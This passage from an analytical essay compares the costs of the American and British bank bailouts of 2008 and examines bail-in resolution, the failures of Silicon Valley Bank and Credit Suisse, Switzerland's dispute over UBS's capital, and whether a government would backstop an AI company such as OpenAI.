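Culpepper and Reinke's theory is meant to explain why the American government made money on its bank bailouts while the British government lost money. They put the American gain at $8–10 billion, about $4 billion of it from warrants, and the British loss at about $14 billion. These figures date from around 2013, when both governments still had money in the banks. The last recipient repaid TARP in September 2023, and Britain sold its last shares in RBS in May 2025. The United States still did better in the final accounts, but bargaining explains less of the gap than the original comparison suggests.

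### The final accounts

The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which estimates the cost of federal programmes for Congress, found that the Capital Purchase Program gained $16 billion on the $205 billion it paid out. The extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America gained another $8 billion, but TARP lost $15 billion on AIG.

The UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest* gives the final figures for RBS, now called NatWest. The state put in £45.5 billion and got back just under £35 billion. Share sales raised £24.8 billion of this and dividends £4.9 billion. The bank also paid £1.5 billion to cancel the Treasury's special dividend rights, and £3.8 billion in fees for insurance against loan losses and a promise of more capital if needed.

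The Lloyds bailout turned out better. The UK government's *Government shareholding in Lloyds Banking Group* (2017) says that the state spent £20.3 billion on a 43% stake. Business Recorder's *Britain's state-rescued Lloyds bank back in private hands* reported that the government had received £21.2 billion, including more than £400 million in dividends, by the time it sold its last shares in May 2017.

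| | Money put in | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Purchase Program | $205 billion | +$16 billion |
| Extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | +$8 billion |
| AIG (TARP money only) | $68 billion | −$15 billion |
| Lloyds | £20.3 billion | +£0.9 billion |
| RBS | £45.5 billion | −£10.5 billion |

The United States gained $24 billion on its banks, and Britain lost £9.6 billion, about 15% of what it put in. Culpepper and Reinke's range for the American gain was too low for the banks alone, but it looks accurate with AIG included, since the net gain on all financial institutions was $9 billion. Their British figure also looks accurate, because AP's *British government is out of the banking business* converts the loss on RBS to $14.1 billion. The match is partly luck, since the pound was worth far more in dollars when the government bought the shares.

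The two countries also account for time differently. The Congressional Budget Office calculates net present value, so it counts a dollar that arrives years later as worth less than a dollar paid out in 2008. The British figures only add up the cash. The National Audit Office's *The return of Lloyds Banking Group to private ownership* points out that the government made a gain on its Lloyds shares only if one ignores the cost of financing them. Borrowing £20.3 billion for five years at 1% would cost about £1 billion, which is more than the gain. In 2018 Britain's official forecasters included financing costs and estimated the loss on RBS at £27 billion, based on share prices that January.

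The terms set in October 2008 explain only part of the British loss. The government announced £37 billion of capital that month but eventually invested £65.8 billion in the two groups. It put in much of the money later, when it already owned a large part of both and could hardly have abandoned them.

### One healthy bank and one failing bank

The design of each scheme affected the result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a healthy bank and a failing bank each need 10 billion of capital, in either currency.

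Under the American scheme, the state buys 10 billion of preference shares in each bank, paying 5% a year, and receives warrants over 1.5 billion of ordinary shares. After three years the healthy bank has paid 1.5 billion in dividends and returns the 10 billion. Its share price has risen by 40%, so the warrants are worth 0.6 billion and the state gains 2.1 billion. The failing bank pays no dividends and its warrants are worthless. Heavy losses have left the bank worth only 8 billion after its debts. Preference shareholders are paid before ordinary shareholders, so the state gets all 8 billion and loses 2 billion.

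Under the British scheme, the healthy bank raises its 10 billion from private investors, so the state earns nothing from it. The state puts 10 billion into ordinary shares in the failing bank and gets 80% of the bank. When the bank is worth 8 billion, the state's shares are worth 6.4 billion, a loss of 3.6 billion.

| Gain or loss for the state, in billions | American scheme | British scheme |
|---|---|---|
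| Healthy bank | +2.1 | 0 |
| Failing bank | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Total | +0.1 | −3.6 |

The American state does better by 3.7 billion. Of this, 2.1 billion comes from including the healthy bank, the part Culpepper and Reinke's theory addresses. The other 1.6 billion comes from holding preference shares instead of ordinary shares in a bank that did badly. If the failing bank had recovered to a value of 20 billion, the British state's 80% would have been worth 16 billion, a gain of 6 billion. The American state would have got back its 10 billion, plus dividends and a modest profit on the warrants. Britain took a larger stake in the recovery of its weakest banks, and at RBS the recovery was too small.

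Britain's 12% dividend would have made little difference, because the state owned most of the bank and so would mostly have been paying itself. If the state also held 10 billion of preference shares in the failing bank, and the bank could afford the dividend, the state would receive 1.2 billion a year. That money would come from the ordinary shareholders, and the state, with 80% of the ordinary shares, would bear 0.96 billion of the cost. Its net gain would be only 0.24 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. A 5% dividend on 10 billion of preference shares in the healthy bank would bring in 0.5 billion, all of it from other people.

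The same is true of the £3.8 billion of fees that RBS paid. The state's stake peaked at 84.4%, and at that level the other shareholders would have borne only about £0.6 billion of the fees. The rest was mostly the state paying itself, because the fees that went to the Treasury lowered the value of the state's shares.

### How a cash profit can hide a subsidy

A government can make money on an investment that no private investor would have made on the same terms. Suppose it pays $10 billion for shares that have an 80% chance of returning $11 billion and a 20% chance of returning $4 billion. The average return is $9.6 billion, so the government should expect to lose money, but it will report a $1 billion profit four times out of five. Private investors would pay even less than $9.6 billion, because the bad outcome would probably come in a deep recession, when they could least afford the loss.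 If they would pay $8.5 billion, the bank has received a $1.5 billion subsidy on the day of the deal, whatever happens afterwards.

Fair-value accounting is meant to measure that subsidy. The fair value of an asset is the price it would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants. Deborah Lucas (2024) argues in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* that governments should count the cost of a rescue this way when they commit the money. Governments usually object that they can borrow more cheaply than private investors. Lucas replies that they can only because taxpayers will cover any losses, which makes taxpayers "effectively conscripted equity holders".

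The table shows Lucas's estimates for some of the institutions that received TARP money. The estimates use valuations of the preference shares and warrants made for the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored TARP.

| | Capital | Subsidy | Subsidy as share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $25 billion | $1.75 billion | 7% |
| Bank of America | $15 billion | $2.55 billion | 17% |
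| JP Morgan | $25 billion | $4.38 billion | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | $10 billion | $2.50 billion | 25% |
| Citigroup, first investment | $25 billion | $9.50 billion | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | $10 billion | $4.25 billion | 43% |
| Citigroup, second investment | $20 billion | $10.00 billion | 50% |
| AIG | $40 billion | $25.20 billion | 63% |

The subsidy varied so much because the Treasury charged strong and weak banks the same price in October. The six banks in the table received $110 billion in that first round, including a subsidy of about $25 billion, or 23%. A government can charge too little for a risk and still make money if the investment turns out well. Half of the Treasury's second investment in Citigroup, which was $20 billion, was a subsidy by this estimate, but the extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America ended with a cash gain of $8 billion.

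In *Paulson's Gift* (2010), Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated a similar cost for the October plan and also estimated its benefits. They measured the change in the market value of the banks' shares and debt when the government announced the plan, after allowing for movements in the wider market. To value the debt, they used the price of credit default swaps, which falls when investors think a bank is less likely to default. The banks' shares and debt gained about $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion. Veronesi and Zingales attribute the net benefit of $86–109 billion to a lower risk of bankruptcy, which they estimate would have destroyed 22% of a bank's value.

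Most of this gain went to people who had lent to the banks. The bondholders of Citigroup and the three former investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, gained the most. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) also finds that unsecured creditors, who had no collateral, were the largest direct beneficiaries of the American rescues as a whole. Comparing what each government earned on its shares misses this benefit, because bondholders who would have lost money in a bankruptcy paid nothing for the protection.

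JP Morgan's shareholders lost from the plan, according to Veronesi and Zingales, even though the bank received capital on terms that Lucas counts as a subsidy of more than $4 billion. The loss fits Dimon's complaint to his board, since the plan also rescued JP Morgan's rivals. It also suggests more plausibly that the Treasury needed some leverage over JP Morgan despite offering cheap capital.

The British government also overpaid. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal impact of the financial interventions* notes that the Treasury bought its bank shares at above the market price, which added £12.4 billion to public debt. That is 19% of the £65.8 billion it invested, close to the 23% subsidy to the six American banks. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, since the British one relies on quoted share prices and the American one on a model. British share prices may also have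 been higher because investors already expected a rescue, in which case the true subsidy was larger. Still, the two percentages don't suggest that the United States paid a much better price for what it bought.

Fair-value estimates are hard to make in a panic, because there is no orderly market from which to take a price. Using the prices of October 2008 would make almost any rescue look like an enormous gift. Lucas therefore avoids the most distressed prices, which means judging what a calm market would have paid. A government that can wait for a panic to pass may also be better placed than a private investor to hold risky shares. These problems make the size of the subsidy uncertain, but they do not make the later cash profit a better measure of it, since nobody in 2008 knew that the economy would recover.

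### The condition of the banks

The British loss is hard to compare with the American gain on the Capital Purchase Program because the British figure covers two failing banking groups, while the American one covers 707 institutions, most of which survived. Moutot argues that the British loss was probably unavoidable because RBS was in a much worse state than officials had expected. If so, the loss reflects the quality of the bank's loans more than the government's negotiating position.

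The American insurer AIG is a fairer comparison for RBS because it was also failing. TARP lost $15 billion of the $68 billion it put into AIG, or 22%, and Britain lost 23% of what it put into RBS. Both governments took most of the ownership and replaced the chief executive, so harsh terms did not prevent a large loss. The comparison is still inexact, because AIG was not a bank and the TARP figure leaves out the profits that the New York Fed made on its own loans to rescue AIG.

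Citigroup is a harder case for this argument. It was the weakest of the big American banks and needed repeated help, yet the government made money on it. Its losses may have been smaller than RBS's, or the government may have chosen better times to buy and sell. The profit does not show that American officials bargained hard, given how much Lucas estimates they overpaid.

### Economic recovery and the timing of sales

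The United States had two advantages once the panic was over. Its economy recovered sooner, as Moutot emphasises, and the value of its preference shares did not depend much on how strong the recovery was. A bank had to redeem them at the price the government had paid, and to do so it only needed to be healthy enough to raise the money. The value of Britain's ordinary shares depended on what investors would pay on the day of each sale.

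Buyers of the government's RBS shares usually paid much less than the government had. The Treasury had bought the shares at an average of 502p, according to Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership*. UKGI, the state-owned company that managed them, was unable to sell any in 2020 because of the pandemic. In March 2021 the Treasury sold about 591 million shares back to the bank at 190.5p each, according to UKGI's *NatWest Group*. Those shares had cost almost £3 billion at the average price and raised £1.1 billion.

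In *NatWest Group*, the minister responsible, Emma Reynolds (2025), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the government sold shares only when doing so was good value for money. That standard compares the sale price with what the shares seemed to be worth at the time and ignores what the government had paid. This is sensible, because a government cannot recover a past loss by refusing to sell. But part of the final loss therefore reflects when successive governments chose to sell, long after the bargaining of 2008 was over. They could have waited for a better price, but only by continuing to pay interest on the money and risking a fall in the price.

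The estimated cost of the British rescue kept changing with share prices. In the 2010 Budget, the Labour government expected to lose £6 billion on all its support for banks. At one point the Office for Budget Responsibility reported that the Treasury's estimate had fallen from £16.5 billion to £8.2 billion since the previous December because shares in RBS and Lloyds had risen. By 2018 the Office's own figure, which included financing costs, was £23 billion. The gap between the two countries could therefore look quite different depending on the year of the estimate.

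### Support outside the capital schemes

Both governments also gave banks loans and guarantees, which the results for bank shares don't include. Lucas estimates that the Federal Reserve's emergency lending included a $21 billion subsidy and the FDIC's expanded insurance a $10 billion subsidy. These sums are small next to the trillions of dollars at risk, mainly because the Federal Reserve lent for short periods and required plenty of collateral. In Britain, the National Audit Office found in 2012 that the fees and interest banks paid for their support did not fully compensate taxpayers for the risk. It estimated that the schemes had transferred at least £5 billion from taxpayers to the financial sector (reproduced in Skinner 2012).

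The largest American rescue was of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. Lucas puts its cost at $311 billion, out of about $500 billion for all the rescues of the crisis. TARP accounts for $90 billion, including an allowance for money the Treasury had not yet spent. Yet by 2014 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid the Treasury $58 billion more in dividends than it had put into them, so many commentators called their rescue profitable. Before the crisis, Lucas and a colleague had estimated that the government's unspoken promise to back the two companies would cost only about $8 billion over ten years. Such a promise looks cheap in normal times because the government will probably never have to keep it.

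The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* shows how much the result depends on the method. It reviews 23 American programmes by adding up cash flows, and observes that lending to sound institutions carried little risk of default once markets were working normally again. But the government made the loans before then, and fair value is meant to measure the risk at the time of the loan.

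Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are little help in judging which government got better terms from its banks, because they were not part of the bargaining with the banks in October 2008 and Britain had no equivalent companies. They do belong in any account of what the crisis cost American taxpayers, and including them makes the United States look much less successful.

### What HSBC's refusal cost Britain

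Culpepper and Reinke argue that Britain lost money partly because HSBC refused state capital, so profits on strong banks could not offset losses on weak ones. Barclays, Santander, HSBC and Nationwide planned to raise a little over £12 billion without the state's help. The US Capital Purchase Program ultimately earned about 7.8% on the money it paid out. By a rough estimate, if the British government had supplied all the capital those four banks planned to raise and earned the same return, it would have gained about £1 billion, roughly a tenth of its loss on RBS.

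The government might have invested more than these banks needed, as the American Treasury did. But even £50 billion, more than the whole October package, would have earned only about £3.9 billion at that rate. The return might have been higher with a 12% dividend, or with warrants in Barclays, whose shares had a long way to recover, but it would have had to be very high to cancel the loss on RBS.

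By Lucas's measure, investing in the healthy banks on American terms would have cost Britain money, because the American government paid even Wells Fargo and JP Morgan more than their shares and warrants were worth. Britain avoided that subsidy when HSBC and Barclays stayed out. The American government clearly ended up with more money, partly because it could bring in strong banks. The evidence that it struck a better bargain is much weaker, because most of the difference in returns came from the losses at RBS, the kind of shares each government held and a recovery that neither could count on in 2008.

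## Whether a large bank can now be allowed to fail

Iceland improvised a way to keep bank services going while the banks' owners and lenders took the losses. After 2008, other governments tried to write similar arrangements into law before the next crisis. If these laws work, a state still depends on payments, deposits and lending, but no longer has to rescue the companies that provide them.

### How a bank could fail on Friday and open on Monday

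The first part of the new system is more capital. The Basel III agreement raised the minimum for Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), a bank's highest-quality capital, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. CET1 consists of ordinary shares and retained profits. The agreement also added buffers above this minimum and a surcharge for the largest banks. This capital makes a bank less likely to fail, but the bank can still run out of it.

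Large banks must plan for their own failure. These plans, often called living wills, set out which subsidiaries take deposits and make payments, which staff and computer systems those subsidiaries share, and how they would keep working if the parent company failed.

The largest banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses. An Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bond pays interest, but it converts into shares or becomes worthless if the bank's capital falls too low or regulators decide the bank is no longer viable. Bail-in bonds absorb losses only in resolution, a legal procedure for winding up or reorganising a failing bank while its essential services continue. In a bail-in, shareholders and creditors absorb the losses instead of taxpayers. Since 2022 an international standard has required the biggest banks to have capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets.

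The table shows an invented bank that loses £9 billion.

| £ billion | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Deposits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Other protected debts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| AT1 bonds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capital | 6 | −3 | 11 |

The authorities take control on Friday evening. Over the weekend they estimate the losses, cancel the old shares and the AT1 bonds, and turn the bail-in bonds into new shares. The bondholders give up claims of £12 billion and receive a bank with £11 billion of capital. On Monday the branches open and payments go through as normal. The bank usually has new managers, who then have months to sell or close parts of the business.

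A bail-in fixes insolvency, but it does not provide cash. Depositors may not trust the estimate of losses made over the resolution weekend, and if they keep withdrawing money, the central bank has to lend to the bank. Even a resolution that costs taxpayers nothing may therefore need huge public loans.

### Why a promise never to rescue is hard to believe

Governments have a reason to promise that they will never rescue a bank again: lenders who believe the promise watch banks more closely and charge them more for taking risks. But keeping the promise may be the wrong choice once a crisis comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), gave the example of a government that doesn't want people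 to build on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they expect the government to give in once there are enough houses.

Suppose that rescuing a bank would cost £20 billion and letting it collapse would cost £60 billion. If lenders expect a rescue, the bank has a 10% chance of failing over the next decade, so the average cost is £2 billion. If they expect no rescue, they restrain the bank and the chance falls to 2%, which brings the average cost down to £1.2 billion. The government therefore gains by promising not to rescue the bank, provided lenders believe it. But if the bank fails anyway, a rescue would cost £40 billion less than a collapse. Lenders can work this out, so they don't believe the promise, and the chance of failure stays at 10%.

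Resolution is meant to make a government's promise not to rescue banks credible by making failure cheaper. If an orderly bail-in costs £15 billion and a rescue costs £20 billion, the government has no reason to break its promise. But suppose ministers see a one in five chance that the bail-in will cause a panic and cost £60 billion. Its expected cost is then £24 billion, and they will choose the rescue. The procedure therefore has to look reliable to frightened officials who have never used it on a large bank.

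### What lenders' belief is worth to a bank

Lenders accept less interest from a bank they expect to be rescued. For a bank with $500 billion of debt, a rate 0.2 percentage points lower saves $1 billion a year. Researchers try to measure this advantage by comparing the interest rates that large and small banks pay, after adjusting for each bank's risk.

Large banks can borrow at lower rates when lenders expect the government to rescue them. In 2014 the IMF estimated that this advantage had been worth up to $70 billion to the most important American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the eurozone. The same year GAO found no such advantage for large American banks by 2013 in most of its models, but most of the models also predicted that it would return if credit risk rose to the level of 2008. A small advantage in calm years therefore doesn't prove that lenders have stopped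 expecting rescues.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu tried to avoid this problem by comparing borrowing costs at the same estimated risk of insolvency. They found that the largest American banks paid much more to borrow after Lehman's failure than before it, and inferred that creditors had come to think a bailout much less likely. This is the best evidence that the reforms changed expectations, although it depends on a model of how close each bank was to insolvency.

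Swiss estimates from 2026 show that the question is still open. The Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026) gives two expert estimates of what another $10 billion of CET1 capital would cost UBS, the country's largest bank. One is $320 million a year and the other $560 million. The lower estimate assumes that a safer bank can pay its investors less. The higher one does not, partly on the assumption that lenders already expect the state to protect them. The $240 million gap shows how much the cost of regulation can depend on whether lenders expect a rescue, but it does not measure the subsidy from that expectation, because the higher estimate also holds shareholders' expected returns constant.

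### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and by the following morning they had tried to withdraw another $100 billion.

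The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits up to $250,000, took over the bank that Friday. About nine-tenths of the deposits were uninsured. The FDIC first said that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a claim on whatever it recovered by selling the bank's assets. By Sunday evening, the government had instead promised that every depositor would have all their money on Monday.

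American law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. On March 12, 2023, officials used an exception for threats to the whole financial system to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, because they feared that companies would move their deposits out of other regional banks. They closed Signature Bank the same day and protected its depositors too. The FDIC later estimated that covering uninsured deposits at the two banks cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks, mainly large ones.

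The government did not protect shareholders, and managers lost their jobs, so the terms were less lenient than in 2008. But it did protect creditors who had chosen to leave large sums uninsured, at a bank that few people had considered too big to fail and that regulators had not required to issue bail-in debt. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the managers for neglecting basic risks and the Fed's own supervisors for being slow to see the problems and then too slow to act. Those findings may help to prevent another such failure, but they do not make it easier to impose losses on depositors.

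### Switzerland leaves its plan unused

Credit Suisse was a much more direct test, because it was one of the roughly 30 banks for which regulators had designed the system. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. Its main capital ratio was still about 14%, far above the minimum, but customers kept leaving. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in UBS shares.

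The state and the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, supported the deal with loans and guarantees.

| Support | Maximum, CHF billion |
|---|---|
| Central bank loans against collateral, announced days earlier | 50 |
| Further central bank loans, with priority in a bankruptcy | 100 |
| Central bank loans guaranteed by the government | 100 |
| Government guarantee against losses on some Credit Suisse assets | 9 |

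Outstanding loans peaked at CHF 168 billion. The banks had repaid the guaranteed loans by the time UBS ended the guarantees that August, so taxpayers lost nothing. As with the American bank shares of 2008, we cannot judge from that outcome how large the risk was in March.

The losses were distributed oddly. Regulators wrote off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received CHF 3 billion. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the financial regulator, FINMA, appealed. Holders of roughly CHF 50 billion of bail-in bonds, which were meant for this situation, lost nothing because UBS took over the debt.

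FINMA had prepared a resolution plan as an alternative. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using it would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Investors were already nervous after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and nobody had ever bailed in a bank of that importance. Her fear fits the invented example above, in which even a modest chance of panic makes a rescue look cheaper. Having a willing buyer made the plan even easier to avoid.

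According to the financial news site Caproasia, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2024 held Credit Suisse's management mainly responsible, but also found that FINMA had made mistakes and that the government had been slow to recognise the crisis. FINMA had allowed the bank concessions on its capital that made the parent company look stronger than it was.

### Was failure manageable after all?

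People who think the reforms worked can point to several successes. In June 2017 European authorities wrote off the shares and riskier bonds of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with nearly €150 billion of assets, and sold it to Santander overnight for €1. Its branches opened the next morning. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC for £1, and every depositor kept their money. After reviewing that year's failures, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded that the framework was basically sound. It asked for work on emergency lending and on American securities law, which could make it harder to convert bonds held by American investors into shares.

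Sceptics point to what governments do when they can avoid using these powers. A few weeks after the sale of Banco Popular, Italy closed two banks in the Veneto region under national law instead of European resolution rules. It spent about €4.8 billion and offered up to €12 billion of guarantees, which protected ordinary bondholders. This case and the American and Swiss decisions of 2023 suggest that time inconsistency is still a serious problem.

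The successes also depended on another bank being ready to buy. No government has yet bailed in a global bank over a weekend and reopened it as an independent bank, so this approach is still mostly untested. Sales also have the drawback of making the buyer larger. The purchase of Credit Suisse left Switzerland with a single global bank, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to rescue it.

### The dispute over UBS's capital

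UBS's balance sheet is about twice the size of the Swiss economy, according to a Reuters report by Hirt, Luthi and Zhu. The government has responded mainly by trying to make the bank less likely to need resolution. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), which sets out the government's proposal of 22 April, argues that a bank in trouble should be able to sell foreign subsidiaries and recover by itself. Credit Suisse could not do this because it had financed its foreign subsidiaries partly with debt, so selling them at a loss would have used up capital that the parent company needed for other risks.

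UBS holds CET1 capital to cover about 45% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries. The finance ministry explains that if the subsidiaries lose $10 billion, the parent loses $10 billion of CET1, but it held only $4.5 billion of that to cover them. The other $5.5 billion has to come from capital meant for the rest of the parent's business. The table applies the same calculation to each proposal.

| CET1 backing for foreign subsidiaries | Main supporters | Gap after a $10 billion loss |
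|---|---|---|
| 45% | Present position | $5.5 billion |
| 50%, with AT1 bonds for up to the other half | UBS | $5 billion |
| 80% | A minority of the lower house's committee | $2 billion |
| 90% | Upper house | $1 billion |
| 100% | Government | None |

UBS's preferred option would have changed little by this measure. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called using AT1 bonds for part of the requirement "bearable" in Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). The finance ministry objects that AT1 bonds absorb losses only once a bank's CET1 ratio falls to 7%, regulators declare the bank no longer viable or the state steps in. By then it is probably too late for the bank to sell subsidiaries and recover without help.

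UBS (2026) replies that Credit Suisse failed because of poor strategy, culture and risk management, and because regulatory concessions hid its weak capital. It cites the parliamentary inquiry's view that proper enforcement of the existing rules would have led to earlier intervention. This is a good argument for stricter supervision, but it does not address the government's point that UBS's own parent company loses capital from the first dollar of a foreign loss, even when everyone follows the rules. The Swiss National Bank made a similar criticism in 2025. It found that UBS already met the requirements due by 2030 but that they overstated its resilience, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank supports measures to increase UBS’s equity capital*.

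The two sides also disagree about the cost. The government estimated in April that its plan would raise the capital requirement by $20 billion, but that UBS would be only about $9 billion short because it already held more than the minimum. UBS estimates that the change would cost it 3 billion a year, according to La Télé's *UBS recule légèrement après le vote du Conseil des États* (2026). Even the higher of the finance ministry's two expert estimates, applied to the full $20 billion, gives only about $1.1 billion a year. UBS would also have time to adjust. WealthBriefingAsia reports that the government planned to start at 65% and phase in the rest over seven years.

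On 23 September 2026 the upper house rejected full backing by 23 votes to 22, then chose 90% by 29 to 16, according to La Télé's *Les États soutiennent la couverture à 90 % des fonds propres d'UBS* (2026). UBS had lobbied members for its own version. On 24 November the lower house's economic committee also backed 90%, by 13 votes to 12. UBS expects to need about $16 billion more capital at that level, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026). UBS's estimate is higher than the government's $9 billion for full backing, probably because UBS is counting the rise in the requirement without subtracting its spare capital.

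The result was not final in early December. The full lower house was due to vote that month, and any disagreement with the upper house would send the bill back and delay it until 2027. The Social Democrats had hinted that they might demand a referendum if parliament weakened the rules. The committee also asked the government to study another way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs.

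### Would UBS leave?

UBS earns much of its income abroad, so it should be better placed than most banks to leave its home country, and it has looked at moving. Hirt and colleagues describe an internal review that favoured London. Bloomberg's *UBS Weighs Options in $26 Billion Showdown With Swiss Government* (2025) reports that investment bankers pitched a merger with a foreign bank as a way to change UBS's home country. UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, also discussed a move to the United States with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Swissinfo reports that executives would rather stay but felt obliged to consider leaving if the proposals did not change.

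Artisan Partners, an American fund manager with over 1.8% of UBS, wrote in September 2026 that there was "no compelling reason" for the bank to remain Swiss, according to Goswami's *UBS shareholder pushes for Swiss exit* (2026). Corriere del Ticino's *Artisan Partners esorta UBS a lasciare la Svizzera* (2026) reports that Artisan blamed the new rules for $36 billion of lost market value. UBS answered that it wanted to keep operating from Switzerland. By mid-November it was reportedly preparing to lose the dispute over capital, as Pejakovic (2026) wrote in *UBS stellt sich laut Bericht auf Niederlage im Kapitalstreit ein*.

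UBS's threat to leave may have won some concessions. The government dropped or softened several smaller measures after consulting banks, cantons and business groups, and full backing failed in the upper house by one vote. But both the upper house and the committee chose a rule that closes about four-fifths of the gap the government had identified. That is a weak result for a bank with so much business abroad. HSBC could refuse state capital and carry on as before, whereas UBS, to leave, would need a foreign regulator willing to take responsibility for it, and probably a merger partner.

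The size of UBS also weakens its threat to move abroad. A country that has just had to rescue one global bank may be partly relieved if another government becomes responsible for the next rescue. However, Switzerland would lose tax revenue, jobs and control over the parent company, and Swiss households and firms would still have deposits at UBS's Swiss business. If the foreign parent failed, the Swiss authorities would still have to keep that business open, with less say over the rest of the bank.

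## Whether a government would have to rescue a failing AI company

Everyone in the Swiss dispute agrees that the state would have to keep UBS's domestic business open, but there is no such agreement about AI companies. The American argument over rescuing one began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips, according to The Edge Singapore.

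### What a backstop would have done

Friar was describing a guarantee on new loans, which is different from rescuing a company that has already failed. According to KION, she said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow a larger share of what it spends.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a government guarantee, lenders will provide $6 billion at 9% interest and the owners have to find the other $4 billion. If the government guarantees the whole loan, lenders will provide $9 billion at 5%. The company then borrows 50% more, yet its annual interest falls from $540 million to $450 million. If demand for AI slumps and the data centre sells for only $5 billion, the owners lose $4 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion without the guarantee. With it, the owners lose $1 billion and the government loses $4 billion.

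| Loss, $ billion | No guarantee | Government guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 4 | 1 |
| Lenders | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 4 |

Friar withdrew the remark that evening. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) also quotes him as saying that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. According to Storyboard18, he added that governments should not pick winners or losers.

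David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He said the United States had at least five major companies building the most advanced AI systems, and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials confirmed on 7 November that they were not considering a backstop.

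These denials did not rule out all government support. Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but the company had written to the White House on 27 October asking for other kinds of help. In a letter to Sacks, Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to use the Defense Production Act to provide grants or loan guarantees. She suspected a "deliberate strategy" of entangling the company with the government and the economy until the state had no choice but to pay. She called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for critical industries, but objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors took the gains.

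A company can profit from looking too big to fail even if no rescue comes. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that this was OpenAI's real interest. Investors lend more readily to a company they expect the government to save, and politicians hesitate to withdraw support from an industry whose collapse they might be blamed for. On this account, Friar's remark was a blunder because the impression worked best unstated, and she prompted the White House to deny it publicly. The argument is persuasive because large banks have gained in the same way, by borrowing more cheaply in years when they needed no help.

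### Why a state might step in

A government might rescue an AI company for financial, strategic or practical reasons, and only some of these were present in 2008.

| Reason | What the government would fear | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading losses | Lenders and shareholders lose so much that credit dries up or the economy shrinks | The panic after Lehman's bankruptcy |
| Rivalry with China | The country falls behind in a technology it considers vital | The American rescue of Lockheed, a military manufacturer, in 1971 |
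| Loss of a service | Companies and public bodies cannot work without the system | The protection of deposits and payments in 2008 |

A bank's failure could hurt both its lenders and the customers who relied on its services. If RBS had closed, within days its lenders would have lost money and its customers would have been unable to pay their bills. Rivalry with another country played no comparable part in the bank rescues.

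According to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Friar did appeal to that rivalry, citing both AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China. The institute replies that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, but a government that treats advanced models as a matter of national security is unlikely to accept that. Leicht argues more convincingly that needing AI does not necessarily mean needing OpenAI. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, the government needs the engineers, models and computing power to remain in American or allied hands, but it does not need to protect the company's shareholders or lenders.

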